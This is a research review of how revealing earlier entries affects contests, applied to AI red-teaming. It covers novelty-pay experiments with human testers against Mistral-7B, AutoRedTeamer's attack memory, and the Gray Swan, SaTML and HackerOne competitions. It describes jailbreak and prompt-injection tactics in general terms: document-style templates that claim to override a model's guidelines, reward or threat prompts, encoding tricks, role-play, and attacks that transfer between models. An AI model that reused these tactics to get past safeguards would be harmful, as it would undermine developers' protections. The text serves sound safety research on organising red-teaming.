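Genuine translators were more sensitive to a strong early entry. After adjusting for task difficulty and posting date, Liu and colleagues estimate that such an entry reduced the number of valid translations by 1.3 per task, when a typical task received four or five. The unadjusted averages differ much less, so this estimate depends partly on the adjustments. The effect on quality is clearer. Valid translations scored 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale when a strong one was already visible, and the best of the later translations scored 0.53 points lower.

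Liu and colleagues attribute much of this decline to better translators choosing other tasks, and the average ability of those who submitted valid work was lower when a strong entry was present. But when they compare translations by the same person, the estimated loss of quality is 0.61 points, almost exactly as large as before. If the absence of good translators were the whole explanation, the work of those who remained should have been no worse. It seems more likely that people put less effort into a task they expected to lose, although the comparison relies on the minority who submitted valid work on more than one task.

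Tripling the prize, by contrast, brought in about three more valid translations per task and raised their average quality by a third of a point. The quality rose because the larger prize attracted better translators, while the same person did no better work for more money. An organiser who raises the prize because a leader is discouraging other contestants may therefore draw in new people without restoring the effort of those already there.

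The planted translations came from two accounts, one with several previous wins and one with none. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two accounts' effects, but they suggest that contests might hide both submissions and users' experience. Their results support hiding submissions more strongly than hiding experience, since a strong translation had much the same effect whether or not its author had won before.

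Submissions were visible on all the tasks in this experiment, and the researchers changed what there was to see, so the experiment did not compare showing submissions with hiding them. A contest that reveals everything might instead receive a weak first entry, which could encourage people to join. The customer could also still use the planted translation, so worse later entries did not necessarily mean a worse final result.

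Taskcn allowed contestants to hide their work by paying for a protection service or by submitting an encrypted file and emailing the password to the customer. Contestants protected only 8% of submissions to the translation tasks, but most translation submissions were machine translations, which had nothing worth protecting. On 28 programming tasks that Liu and colleagues posted at the same time, contestants protected 53% of submissions. If contestants can choose whether to disclose their work, they may therefore be most likely to hide the work that others would most like to read.

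The timing of entries on Taskcn also fits the theory that people gain by waiting when they can see earlier entries. After adjusting for difficulty, people who had won before submitted valid translations about 0.7 days later than people who had not. This might mean only that experienced translators spent longer on their work. But Liu and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which contestants who could choose when to enter an all-pay contest also learned to enter late.

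### When contestants have to be original

Translators could all aim at the same good translation, but an entry in a contest for creative ideas has little value if it resembles earlier ones, so later contestants have to avoid the ideas they see. In five experiments on such contests, two of them in the field, seeing many competing ideas made people's ideas less creative, and performance fell steadily as the number of visible ideas increased. People felt less free to express their own ideas when they had to differ from so many others, even though plenty of good possibilities remained.

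This is surprising because people in brainstorming groups often benefit from seeing more of each other's ideas. Competition seems to explain the difference, because a rival's idea becomes an obstacle when copying is not allowed. Showing only a few earlier ideas reduced the harm, and so did grouping similar ones.

These contests resemble red-teaming competitions that pay only for new failures. In theory, publishing every known failure helps testers avoid duplication, but a tester who opens a list of 8,000 successful prompts may conclude that nothing is left to find. A list of 30 types of attack, with one or two examples of each, would convey most of the same information and make the gaps easier to see. The experiments on creative ideas suggest this design is worth trying, although none of them involved people attacking AI systems.

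Other innovation research is mixed on how people respond to existing ideas. ESMT Berlin's press release *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* reports that interactions among outside contributors drew their attention to existing ideas and away from novel ones. It recommends that companies wanting diverse ideas limit these interactions, and suggests making the ideas they select less visible, since contributors may otherwise try to guess what the company wants. In red-teaming, publishing only the attacks that judges accepted could similarly lead testers to learn what pleases the judges instead of looking for unfamiliar failures.

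On the other hand, *Why the ideas of others may be your secret innovation engine*, a blog post from the German business university KLU, reports that evaluating other people's ideas can make the evaluators more innovative. The two claims are compatible if it matters what people do with an idea. Someone who has to judge its strengths and weaknesses may learn more from it than someone who only checks whether it is taken.

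### Applying the results to finding failures

The experiments differed in what they revealed to contestants and what kind of success they paid for, so their results cannot be combined into one estimate of the effect of disclosure.

| Experiment | What people could see | Could they build on it? | How they won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contests with sequential moves* | Earlier effort | No | By chance, in proportion to investment |
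| Boudreau and Lakhani | Scores in every group, and code in some | Yes, and the original authors could earn money | With one of the five highest scores |
| Liu and colleagues | Full translations, unless their authors hid them | They could copy them, but copies counted as invalid | With the best translation |
| Contests for creative ideas | Rivals' full ideas | Only by producing something different | With the most creative ideas |

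The programming contest comes closest to measuring coverage, because Boudreau and Lakhani counted distinct approaches. The researchers at Harvard Medical School needed one fast and accurate program, so once they had it, they lost little if nobody developed an inferior approach further. For a developer repairing an AI model, however, an attack that seldom works may expose a weakness that the most successful attack misses. Convergence is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for a red-teaming organiser than it was for Harvard.

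However, testers might try fewer methods and still find more failures if they could all use a template as versatile as the simulation template in the Gray Swan competition. An experiment on disclosure in red-teaming would therefore need to count methods and failures separately.

The prize rules also limit what we can conclude from these results. Boudreau and Lakhani rewarded high scores, so contestants had good reason to copy the leading program. If contestants earned money only for finding new failures, the narrowing might be weaker or disappear.

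Discouragement should also depend on how many prizes remain. On Taskcn, one excellent translation made the task's only prize harder for others to win. In a competition with a separate prize for each of 40 tasks, an excellent attack on one task leaves 39 other prizes, and testers who see it may switch tasks instead of giving up. This would improve coverage as long as the attack does not also work on the other tasks.

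## Experiments with human and automated red-teamers

If an organiser pays only for new failures, testers have little reason to copy each other, but they need some way of knowing what is new. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 policy brief by the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter, proposed a payment rule that would give them this information. Testers would earn more for attacks that caused greater harm and for attacks unlike those that others had already found. The brief appeared just after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models but does not specify how to do it. When the three economists tried a rule of this kind on people attacking a real language model, the attacks became less harmful and hardly any more varied.

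### One number about earlier attempts

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) describes two experiments from April and July 2025, which the researchers preregistered by publishing their predictions in advance. They recruited 521 people for the first and 554 for the second through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassment. Most of the numbers here come from a fuller account in Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

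Software gave every reply from the model two scores. OpenAI's moderation tool rated how harassing the reply was, from 0 to 1. The other score measured novelty, from 0 for a near-copy of an earlier reply to 1 for something completely different. To calculate it, the software converted each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and measured the distance to the nearest reply that anyone in the same group had already obtained. The comparison left out replies from the tester's current chat, so a tester could refine an attack without losing novelty.

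About half of the testers, chosen at random, formed a control group that saw only the harassment score. Their bonus for each chat depended on the most harassing reply they got. The others, the novelty group, saw both scores and earned a bonus that depended on the product of the two. All they learned about earlier attempts came from the novelty score, which showed how close the model's reply to them had come to an earlier one. They never saw other testers' messages or the replies those testers got.

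Multiplying pay by a novelty score below 1 reduces it, and people who earn less may work less. The second experiment therefore used novelty scores from 1 to 2, which meant the novelty group earned at least as much as the control group for the same harassment.

| Group | Scores on the screen | Share of the full bonus for a reply with 0.6 harassment and 0.4 novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Control, both experiments | Harassment | 60% |
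| Novelty pay, first experiment | Harassment and novelty | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| Novelty pay, second experiment | Harassment and novelty | 0.6 × 1.4 = 84% |

If low pay explained a poor result in the first experiment, the result should improve in the second.

### Less harassment and little extra variety

Rehse and colleagues wanted replies that were both severe and new, so their main measure was harassment multiplied by novelty, which they call novelty-weighted harassment. They took the highest value among the replies in each chat, then averaged these values over each person's three chats.

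| | First experiment, control | First experiment, novelty pay | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 248 | 273 | 287 | 267 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty (0 to 1) | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Messages per chat | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Types of attack per chat | 3.15 | 2.81 | 3.23 | 2.99 |

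Replies in the novelty group were 28% less harassing in the first experiment and 22% less in the second, while novelty rose by about 1% in each. Novelty-weighted harassment therefore fell by 22% and 19%.

The p-values usually given for these falls, 0.025 and 0.037, come from one-sided tests of whether the control group did better. Because the researchers had predicted the opposite, a two-sided test is fairer, and it gives 0.050 and 0.074. The second value misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, although Walter calls both differences significant. The fall in harassment alone is more certain, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016, and chance would be unlikely to produce such similar results twice.

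Low pay probably does not explain the fall. The novelty group sent fewer messages in the first experiment, as one would expect from people earning less, but the two groups sent about the same number in the second. In that experiment, a point of harassment was also worth more money to the novelty group than to the control group, yet the novelty group still produced less harassment.

Walter's explanation is that pursuing two goals at once was too demanding. The pay formula offers some support for this. Raising a reply's novelty from 0.35 to 0.45 without changing its harassment increases the bonus by 29% in the first experiment. In the second, where the same scores count as 1.35 and 1.45, it increases the bonus by only 7%. A tester trying to maximize the bonus in the second experiment would therefore have concentrated on harassment and mostly ignored novelty. Harassment still fell almost as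 much as in the first, which suggests that testers gave the novelty score on their screens more attention than its effect on the bonus justified.

That is only suggestive, because pay and information changed together. The novelty group saw the novelty score and was paid based on it, while the control group did neither. Walter writes that the design isolates the effect of the novelty signal, but it cannot separate that effect from the effect of payment. Separating them would take two more groups, one that saw the score without earning from it and one that earned from it without seeing it.

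The rule saved money in the first experiment. The novelty group earned about 7% of the full bonus per chat on average, and the control group earned at least 22%. The organiser therefore got 78% as much novelty-weighted harassment from the novelty group as from the control group, for less than a third of the bonus money. Everyone also received a fixed fee, so the saving on the whole budget was smaller. In the second experiment, where novelty increased pay, the control group was better value. An organiser might make a similar saving by cutting the bonus for harassment, but neither experiment tested this.

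### Whether the novelty score widened the search

The testers' own messages were slightly more varied in the novelty group. Walter measured how far each message lay from the average message in its group. The typical distance was 0.924 in the novelty group and 0.921 in the control group in the first experiment, and 0.925 and 0.924 in the second. These differences are only 0.3% and 0.2%, though with thousands of messages they are statistically clear. But when Walter had a language model sort the attacks into types, the novelty group used fewer types per chat in both experiments.

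The novelty group made less use of the most popular approach, hate speech, which appeared in 37% of their chats in the first experiment, compared with 46% in the control group. The second experiment showed a similar gap. But when both groups used the same type of attack, the novelty group usually elicited less harassment.

The results differ if we exclude harmless replies, which are of little use to an organiser even when they are novel. Walter repeated the comparison at four harassment thresholds from 0.1 to 0.75, counting only replies above each threshold. The novelty group's replies were significantly more novel in seven of the eight comparisons. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, their average novelty was 0.425 against 0.406 in the first experiment and 0.419 against 0.403 in the second. Novelty-weighted harassment was also significantly higher in four of the eight. Rehse and colleagues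 conclude that novelty pay may work if the organiser first requires a minimum level of harm.

This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the threshold removes the novelty group's failed attempts from the comparison. A group that found 50 severe replies could have a higher average novelty than one that found 100, even if the 100 covered more kinds of failure. The small p-values may also be less reliable than they look, because one tester can contribute dozens of replies. The novelty group's running total of novelty-weighted harassment never overtook the control group's, among either the more or the less successful testers. A proper test of the proposal would reward novelty only in replies that are sufficiently harmful.

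A single novelty score also gives testers little help in finding unexplored attacks. A low score means that someone has already tried something similar, but it doesn't show what remains untried, and a tester who gets a high score may only have changed the subject. The score is even less useful for working out how to succeed. In the first experiment, the three most common types of attack (hate speech, insults and promoting violence) were associated with average harassment scores between about 0.19 and 0.35. Fewer testers asked the model for more examples or nastier ones, or used role-play, but these approaches were associated with higher scores. Asking for more or nastier examples averaged 0.55 in the control group and 0.58 in the novelty group, and role-play averaged 0.52 and 0.44.

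Some of that gap is misleading, since people tend to ask for a nastier version only after the model has produced something nasty. Even so, many testers seem to have believed that abusing the model was the best way to make it abusive. They might have dropped this idea after seeing two or three attacks that worked. The less successful half of testers contributed almost nothing to either group's total, so they had the most to gain from seeing how others succeeded. Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest suggests that the testers' approaches would also have become more alike.

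The 2025 draft still contains placeholders for tables and citations, and it is inconsistent about the sample size. It twice gives the sample as "over 200 participants", but its account of the design gives 521 recruits for the first experiment and 554 for the second. Walter's later thesis reports 1,563 and 1,662 chats, exactly three for each recruit, so the larger numbers appear to be right. The draft also says that the groups sent similar numbers of messages in both experiments and that the novelty group's replies were more novel above every threshold, but the thesis reports an exception to each of these results.

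Neither version provides much evidence about professional red-teamers or well-defended models. Rehse and colleagues chose Mistral-7B because it was easy to provoke, which gave them enough successes to compare. On a model that almost never fails, nearly every reply would score close to zero for harassment, so multiplying by novelty would barely change anyone's bonus.

### Steering testers before they start

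Before a contest opens, there are no earlier attempts to show, but an organiser can still influence what testers try by including a worked example of an attack in the instructions. This is also a form of content disclosure.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged in length from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and in scope from one narrow risk to any bad behaviour. Some included complete attacks as examples.

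To measure the effect of such differences, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

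| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Names only a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short, medium and long | 18.0%, 14.9% and 19.2% |
| With examples, and without | 21.7% and 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm, and without | 15.1% and 18.7% |

The researchers deliberately varied only one feature in the table, the level of detail in the instruction, and its effect depended on the type of harm. For psychological harm, the success rate was 20.7% with the broad instruction, 16.0% with the narrower one and 22.7% with the specific one. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell each time the instruction became more detailed. Naming a severe physical harm apparently triggered refusals in the best-defended target, whereas a vaguer request sometimes succeeded.

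Examples are most relevant to the question of disclosure, and instructions with examples had 1.5 times the success rate of those without. But rewriting did not add or remove examples, so this result compares only five original texts, with at most two in one of the groups, and those texts differ in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also applies to their result on definitions. They found the same patterns with a more capable model as the attacker and again with it as a target, but this does little to solve the problem, because the instructions were still based on the same five originals.

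Their success rates also don't show whether examples narrow the search. An attacker that imitates an example may break the model more often but in fewer ways. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit what an exercise can find, since few reported failures in an area may mean only that the instructions didn't ask for them. This is a reason to publish the instructions with the results, as they recommend.

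All the attackers in the study were AI models. People might follow instructions less literally or get bored with them. But many testers are now automated, and for these the study is direct evidence that the organiser's wording affects the outcome. To measure the effect of showing earlier attacks, organisers should therefore give otherwise identical instructions to testers who see those attacks and testers who don't.

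### Automated testers with a memory

Some automated red-teaming systems keep a record of their earlier attacks and consult it before choosing the next one. This is in effect a fully sequential contest in which one system makes every attempt. Such a system reads a description of the harm to cause, looks up similar past cases, and picks a method that worked on them. After attacking the target model, it has another model judge the reply and stores the result. If the attack failed, it can modify the attack or add a second method and try again.

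*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind with three types of memory. One stores past cases together with the attacks used on them. Another tracks how often the system has used each method, how often the method succeeded and what it cost. A third records what the system has just tried on the current case. A separate part of the system reads new research papers and adds promising methods to a library.

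Zhou and colleagues ran the system without the memory (an ablation) to find out how much the memory contributed. The target was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the test cases came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| How the system chose its attacks | Success rate | Queries per case | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its memory | 69% | 16 | 23 |
| By its own judgement, without the memory | 43% | 24 | 56 |
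| At random | 12% | 20 | 167 |

A query is one call to a language model. The last column shows queries divided by the success rate. With the memory, the system succeeded 26 percentage points more often and needed less than half as many queries per success.

In the bottom row, the system chose at random from a collection of published and newly invented attacks and succeeded only 12% of the time. Much of the benefit came from knowing which attack suited which case, and a large part of that knowledge came from the record of past results. Organisers who publish attack strategies may therefore help later testers much more if they include success rates. Human experts might need the rates less, since they can often guess which attacks suit a target.

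Adding methods to the library made less difference. In a test on another model, Llama-3.1-70B, the system succeeded 75% of the time with four human-designed methods, 78% with only the methods it had added itself, and 82% with both. The two tests used different targets, so we cannot compare the gains exactly.

A system can reach a high success rate without an attack memory. AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival system that Zhou and colleagues class as lacking this kind of memory, broke GPT-4o 76% of the time. But it needed about 60,000 queries of preparation, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer.

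### What memory does to variety

The ablation measured success and cost but not variety, which matters just as much to a developer who wants coverage. Zhou and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on variety. They plotted AutoRedTeamer's successful test cases by meaning and found that these covered a wider area than those of PAIR, a simpler system that refines one attack at a time. But this compares two complete systems, so the memory may not have contributed to the difference.

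They also compared the methods AutoRedTeamer chose for the first tenth of its cases, when its memory was almost empty, with those it chose for the last tenth. Their text describes the later choices as more diverse, since the system had started to use methods it had neglected, while the caption describes a shift towards cheap and effective methods. Both can be true for a while, because a system that discovers good methods will first add them to the ones it already uses. Its selection rule then determines whether it keeps using the others.

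Such a rule can permanently exclude a useful method because of early bad luck. Suppose a method works 30% of the time but fails on its first two tries, which happens 49% of the time. A system that always picks the method with the best record will drop it and never learn that it works. AutoRedTeamer's instructions are to balance proven attacks against neglected ones, which should reduce this problem. But it is designed to put success rate first and to prefer wider coverage only when two approaches succeed about equally often.

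Another way to organise a memory is as a grid, with one square for each combination of harm and style of attack. Rainbow Teaming works this way. It keeps the best attack it has found for each square and tries to fill the empty ones. A new attack competes only with others of its own kind, so a weak attack in an unusual style is kept even if there is a much stronger one in a familiar style. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Rainbow Teaming broke GPT-4o only 16% of the time, but they measured success on a fixed list of requests, whereas the method is designed to produce variety. A grid, like any preset list, also omits kinds of attack that nobody thought of.

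Rewarding novelty directly has worked better for machines than it did for Rehse and colleagues' human testers. Automated attackers trained only to succeed tend to settle on a few effective prompts. When also rewarded for novelty, they covered more kinds of attack and succeeded at least as often. A likely reason for the difference is that a program can adjust to two goals over many thousands of attempts, while the people on Prolific had three chats. An organiser might therefore pay human testers for severity alone and leave the search for unusual attacks to automated ones, although nobody in these studies tried this.

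### Testing disclosure directly

None of these studies randomly assigned testers to see or not see each other's attacks. Walter writes that no earlier study had experimentally tested how to coordinate several human testers working at once, and his own testers saw only a novelty score. AutoRedTeamer's memory is closer to disclosing the attacks themselves, but the system learns only from its own attempts. The ablation shows how useful earlier attempts can be to a tester who has them. It doesn't test whether competitors would share their attempts or be discouraged by rivals, because the system has no rivals and no prize that would reward hiding a good attack.

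Automated testers would make such a trial fairly cheap. An organiser could set up twenty groups of ten identical systems. In ten of the groups, the systems would share a memory within their group, and in the other ten, each system would have a private memory. Every system would have the same instructions and the same number of queries. The organiser would then count distinct failures and distinct methods separately for each group. If sharing raised the success rate but reduced the number of distinct failures, the organiser could try keeping memories private until halfway through and then sharing them, as Boudreau and Lakhani did with code.

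The same trial with people would cost more and would have to include a prize, because the prize gives human testers their reason to withhold attacks or give up. It could start with three groups, one that sees nothing, one that sees a short list of attack types with their success rates, and one that sees the full attacks.

Organisers who already use systems with a memory face a more immediate problem when they compare models, because practice on one model carries over to the next. They can avoid this by clearing the memory before each test. To test how the models stand up to an experienced attacker, they can instead give the system the same stored record before every test.

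## What AI red-teaming competitions have disclosed and what their data show

The organisers of the best-documented AI red-teaming competitions kept attacks private while testers were competing. They differed in how long the attacks stayed private and who saw them first.

### Rules on sharing attacks

The most detailed public rules come from the month-long agent challenge that Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) held in March and April 2025. Gray Swan's rules page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, required testers to keep every submission private until 30 days after the event. Testers could follow leaderboards, and automated judging showed them immediately whether their own attacks had worked. Every Saturday for four weeks, the organisers added new behaviours to provoke, so people who joined late still had fresh targets.

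Of the $171,800 in prizes, half ($86,000) went to leaderboard prizes for the testers with the most breaks, and another $45,000 was shared among all testers in proportion to their breaks. Testers could also earn $300 for being the first to break a given model on all of a week's behaviours. The proportional pool resembles a Tullock contest, with breaks in place of effort and a share of the money in place of a chance to win it. The leaderboard prizes are closer to an all-pay contest, because a tester who finished one break behind a rival lost the higher place. Because both ran at the same time under the same leaderboards, which incentive the visible scores affected cannot be determined from the results.

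Speed also helped testers, because it broke ties, and the sharing ban removed the main reason for holding back a versatile template. But the rules paid every tester who broke the same model on the same behaviour, whether or not the method was new. Only the $10,000 for over-refusals (harmless requests that a model wrongly turned down) required variety, and a tester's entries had to differ only from each other, not from other testers' entries.

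Other organisers have made different choices. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an older contest at the machine-learning conference SaTML. Teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret, then attacked each other's. All entrants agreed in advance that the organisers would publish every attack conversation at the end. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* is a public game in which players try to make models say forbidden words. Its organisers planned to release the data after a "short responsible disclosure delay", but did not say how long it would be.

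According to *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by the entrant ndurner, OpenAI's Kaggle contest asked for previously unreported vulnerabilities in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and a jury of experts chose the winners. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes Security Arena, where entrants submitted attacking and defending programs instead of individual prompts, so the organisers could run the programs on scenarios reserved for the final scoring.

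| Contest | What was visible | To whom, and when | What earned a prize or a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | All attack conversations and defences | Everyone, after the contest | Extracting the most secrets in the fewest attempts, or building the defence that the fewest attackers broke |
| RedTeam Arena | Rankings; later, the attack data | Everyone; rankings live, data after a short delay | Winning rounds against models |
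| Gray Swan agent challenge, 2025 | Leaderboards; later, attacks | Everyone saw leaderboards during the contest; sponsoring labs received the attacks; testers could share theirs after 30 days | Number of breaks, speed, first breaks, a newcomer's first break, over-refusals |
| OpenAI gpt-oss contest on Kaggle | Prompts, code and a written report from at least one entrant | Everyone, after the contest | Previously unreported vulnerabilities, as judged by experts |
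| Gray Swan prompt injection contest, late 2025 | Full attack data; 95 selected attacks | Government institutes got all the data, labs got part of it, and the public got the 95 | Breaks, from a $40,000 pool |
| Security Arena, 2026 | Ten development scenarios, with 21 others held back | Entrants, before final scoring | Results on the 21 held-back scenarios |

Gray Swan has since turned its prompt injection contest into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, in the first quarter of 2026, and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use, which Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming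 contest*. A 30-day delay in sharing attacks is less of a barrier when rounds are this frequent. If testers may share one month's attacks just as the next month's round opens, they can build on those attacks in the new round, which makes the series sequential even though each contest is closed.

### Who sees the attacks first

Organizers can share attacks with labs and government institutes while delaying their public release. Gray Swan (2025) gave the labs that sponsored the agent challenge the full set of attacks. According to Dziemian and colleagues, each lab in the later prompt injection contest received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while UK AISI and CAISI received all the attacks.

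Gray Swan itself sees every attack, and its use of them seems to have changed. In the 2025 rules, the company told testers that it did not train its defences on their attacks. A later Forbes article in Bosnian, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, reports that Gray Swan uses contest data to train both an automated attacker called Shade and a commercial filter called Cygnal. The promise may have covered only the 2025 event. Either way, to know the disclosure policy, testers have to ask what the organiser will do with their attacks as well as what rivals will see.

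Organisers can also hide the identities of the target models. In its 2025 rules, Gray Swan threatened to disqualify testers who tried to identify the anonymous models. In the prompt injection contest, it gave each tester a different random set of model names, to stop names from influencing which models people attacked. This also makes it harder for testers to share tips about particular models, because the same model can have different names for different testers.

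### What testers found without seeing each other's attacks

Testers in the 2025 challenge achieved about 62,000 breaks and broke all 22 models on all 44 behaviours, an average of 64 breaks for each of the 968 combinations of model and behaviour. A developer who wanted one example of each failure received far more breaks than it needed, though some of the 64 would have used different methods. The repeated breaks do help measure each model's robustness. Testers needed 68 attempts per break against the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 15 against the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B.

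Five testers tied for first place with 924 breaks each, and Gray Swan separated them by speed. The next two had 910 and 899. Since 924 is 21 times 44, the five may have broken every behaviour on all the models that counted for them, although Gray Swan does not say so. If they did, their order on the leaderboard reflected only their speed and not any difference in their skill at finding breaks. Ranking testers by total prize money also gives a different order, since the fourth-placed tester won $9,262, the most in the top ten, while the first-placed tester won $7,332.

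In the prompt injection contest, which CAISI helped to analyse, the number of times each model was broken rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Testers therefore didn't run out of successful attacks. They also didn't become dramatically more successful overall, which one might have expected if good methods had spread through the whole field. But the steady rate is hard to interpret, because testers may have improved while the easier targets ran out, and because the organisers replaced the targets partway through.

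Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 were exceptions to the steady rate, as breaks of both models jumped when someone discovered a template that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five such templates, and for four of them a single person had written every successful attack. One of these, which imitated a formal document that overrode the model's guidelines, worked in eight scenarios and on five models, but nobody else appears to have used it.

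This is the best available evidence that hiding attacks keeps good ideas from spreading beyond their inventors, but it is not conclusive. The researchers grouped attacks by similarity of wording, so an attack that reworded a borrowed idea might have fallen outside the group. Nine people also contributed to the fifth template, which opens with harmless material such as a job application before giving malicious commands. They may have copied each other in private, or they may all have known the trick already.

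The SaTML contest shows that shared background knowledge can lead teams to duplicate much of each other's work. All three prize-winning defences planted false secrets to mislead attackers, and two of them also tampered with capital letters so that a leaked secret would be wrong. Attackers often guessed correctly that rivals had built defences like their own. One winning team defeated the tampering by having the model list each character of the secret and state whether it was a capital. Two of the three winning defence teams also won attack prizes.

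Attackers eventually broke all 44 defences that the organisers had accepted. Their 5,461 successful conversations had only 408 different openings, where two openings count as the same if their first 20 characters match. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that many teams varied a common structure. The measure is crude, since it treats any two messages that begin "You are a helpful as" as the same and doesn't separate a team's reuse of its own template from similarity between teams. Still, an organiser cannot assume that keeping entries secret will make them varied.

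### How quickly strategies spread

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. About 98% of these 217 players solved the easiest challenge and 34% solved the hardest. The paper claims to show how quickly attack strategies spread, but its logs record when people opened and solved challenges, not whether they learned from each other.

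The timings suggest that most players did not need to wait to learn a strategy from others. The median time to a first solve was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but only about 19 minutes from when the player first opened a challenge. Solves accumulated over several days largely because players started at different times, and many probably already knew the standard tricks, such as asking for the answer in an encoded form.

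Harder methods may not have spread much. Of the 170 players who opened the final challenge, 96 never solved it. If a working solution had circulated widely, more of them should have succeeded, unless they had already stopped playing. A better test would compare players of similar skill who opened the same challenge early and late. If the late starters needed fewer tries, they might have learned from the early ones.

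Some testers feel pressure to avoid methods that are already widely known. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work. One recalled a manager telling testers to use their imagination, assuming that engineers would already have blocked any method documented online. Another thought that testers who knew how developers had trained a model became less creative, because they looked for flaws in the training and ran into the defences built around it.

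Known attack tactics can still work. In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, attempts that promised the model a reward or threatened it with punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time, even though researchers had discussed such tactics well before the contest. The best strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, succeeded 4.3% of the time. If an organiser publishes old attacks and pays only for new ones, nobody earns anything by checking whether the old ones still work. The organiser would have to rerun the old attacks or could miss that they still succeed.

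These interviews concern employees who answer to a manager, whereas a contestant who ignores the advice loses at most a prize. The interviews therefore show how pressure to be novel can arise, but not how common it is in contests.

### Attacks that work on other models

A published attack can help other testers, or criminals, much more if it also works on models besides the one it first broke. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on every model in the prompt injection contest.

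| Model that the attacks had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same one-way pattern in the 2025 challenge, with attacks transferring from robust models to weaker ones. It also finds that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

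Part of the pattern may arise because testers could switch between models, so someone who finally broke Claude Opus 4.5 may have used an attack that had already succeeded elsewhere. The data also included only 44 attacks from that model, and each rerun gave an attack just one chance. But the difference between 0% in one direction and at least 44% in the other is too large for these problems to explain easily.

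Early disclosure is more useful when attacks transfer between models. Suppose a tester breaks the most robust of 13 models with an attack that has a 60% chance of working on each of the others. If the organiser publishes it that day, the remaining testers can expect to break about seven more models with it. They could then spend their time on the other five or so, or on finding out why the attack works. They would learn much less about the strong models from an attack on the weakest one.

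The same figures imply that publication is more dangerous, because a criminal who reads the attack can also use it against about seven models, and fixing the one the tester broke leaves the rest exposed. Suppose five developers are affected and each has an 80% chance of fixing the problem within 30 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five are ready when a 30-day embargo ends is 33%. An embargo that is long enough for the first developer may therefore be too short for the others, especially if nobody has told them about the attack.

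Attacks can also work on models that were not targets in the contest. On one such model, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the rerun attacks worked. That was lower than the 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it still left hundreds of working attacks.

When choosing which attacks to publish, Gray Swan considered whether they might transfer to other models. It released the test software and 95 attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model. This selection limits the danger, but it leaves out the attacks from which other testers and researchers could learn the most about stronger models.

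### The case for waiting and the case for publishing

Developers and outside researchers disagree about how much time developers need to fix a weakness. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak (an attack that gets past a model's safeguards) once they know about it, and that some methods, given a few examples, can block a whole class of attacks. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines.

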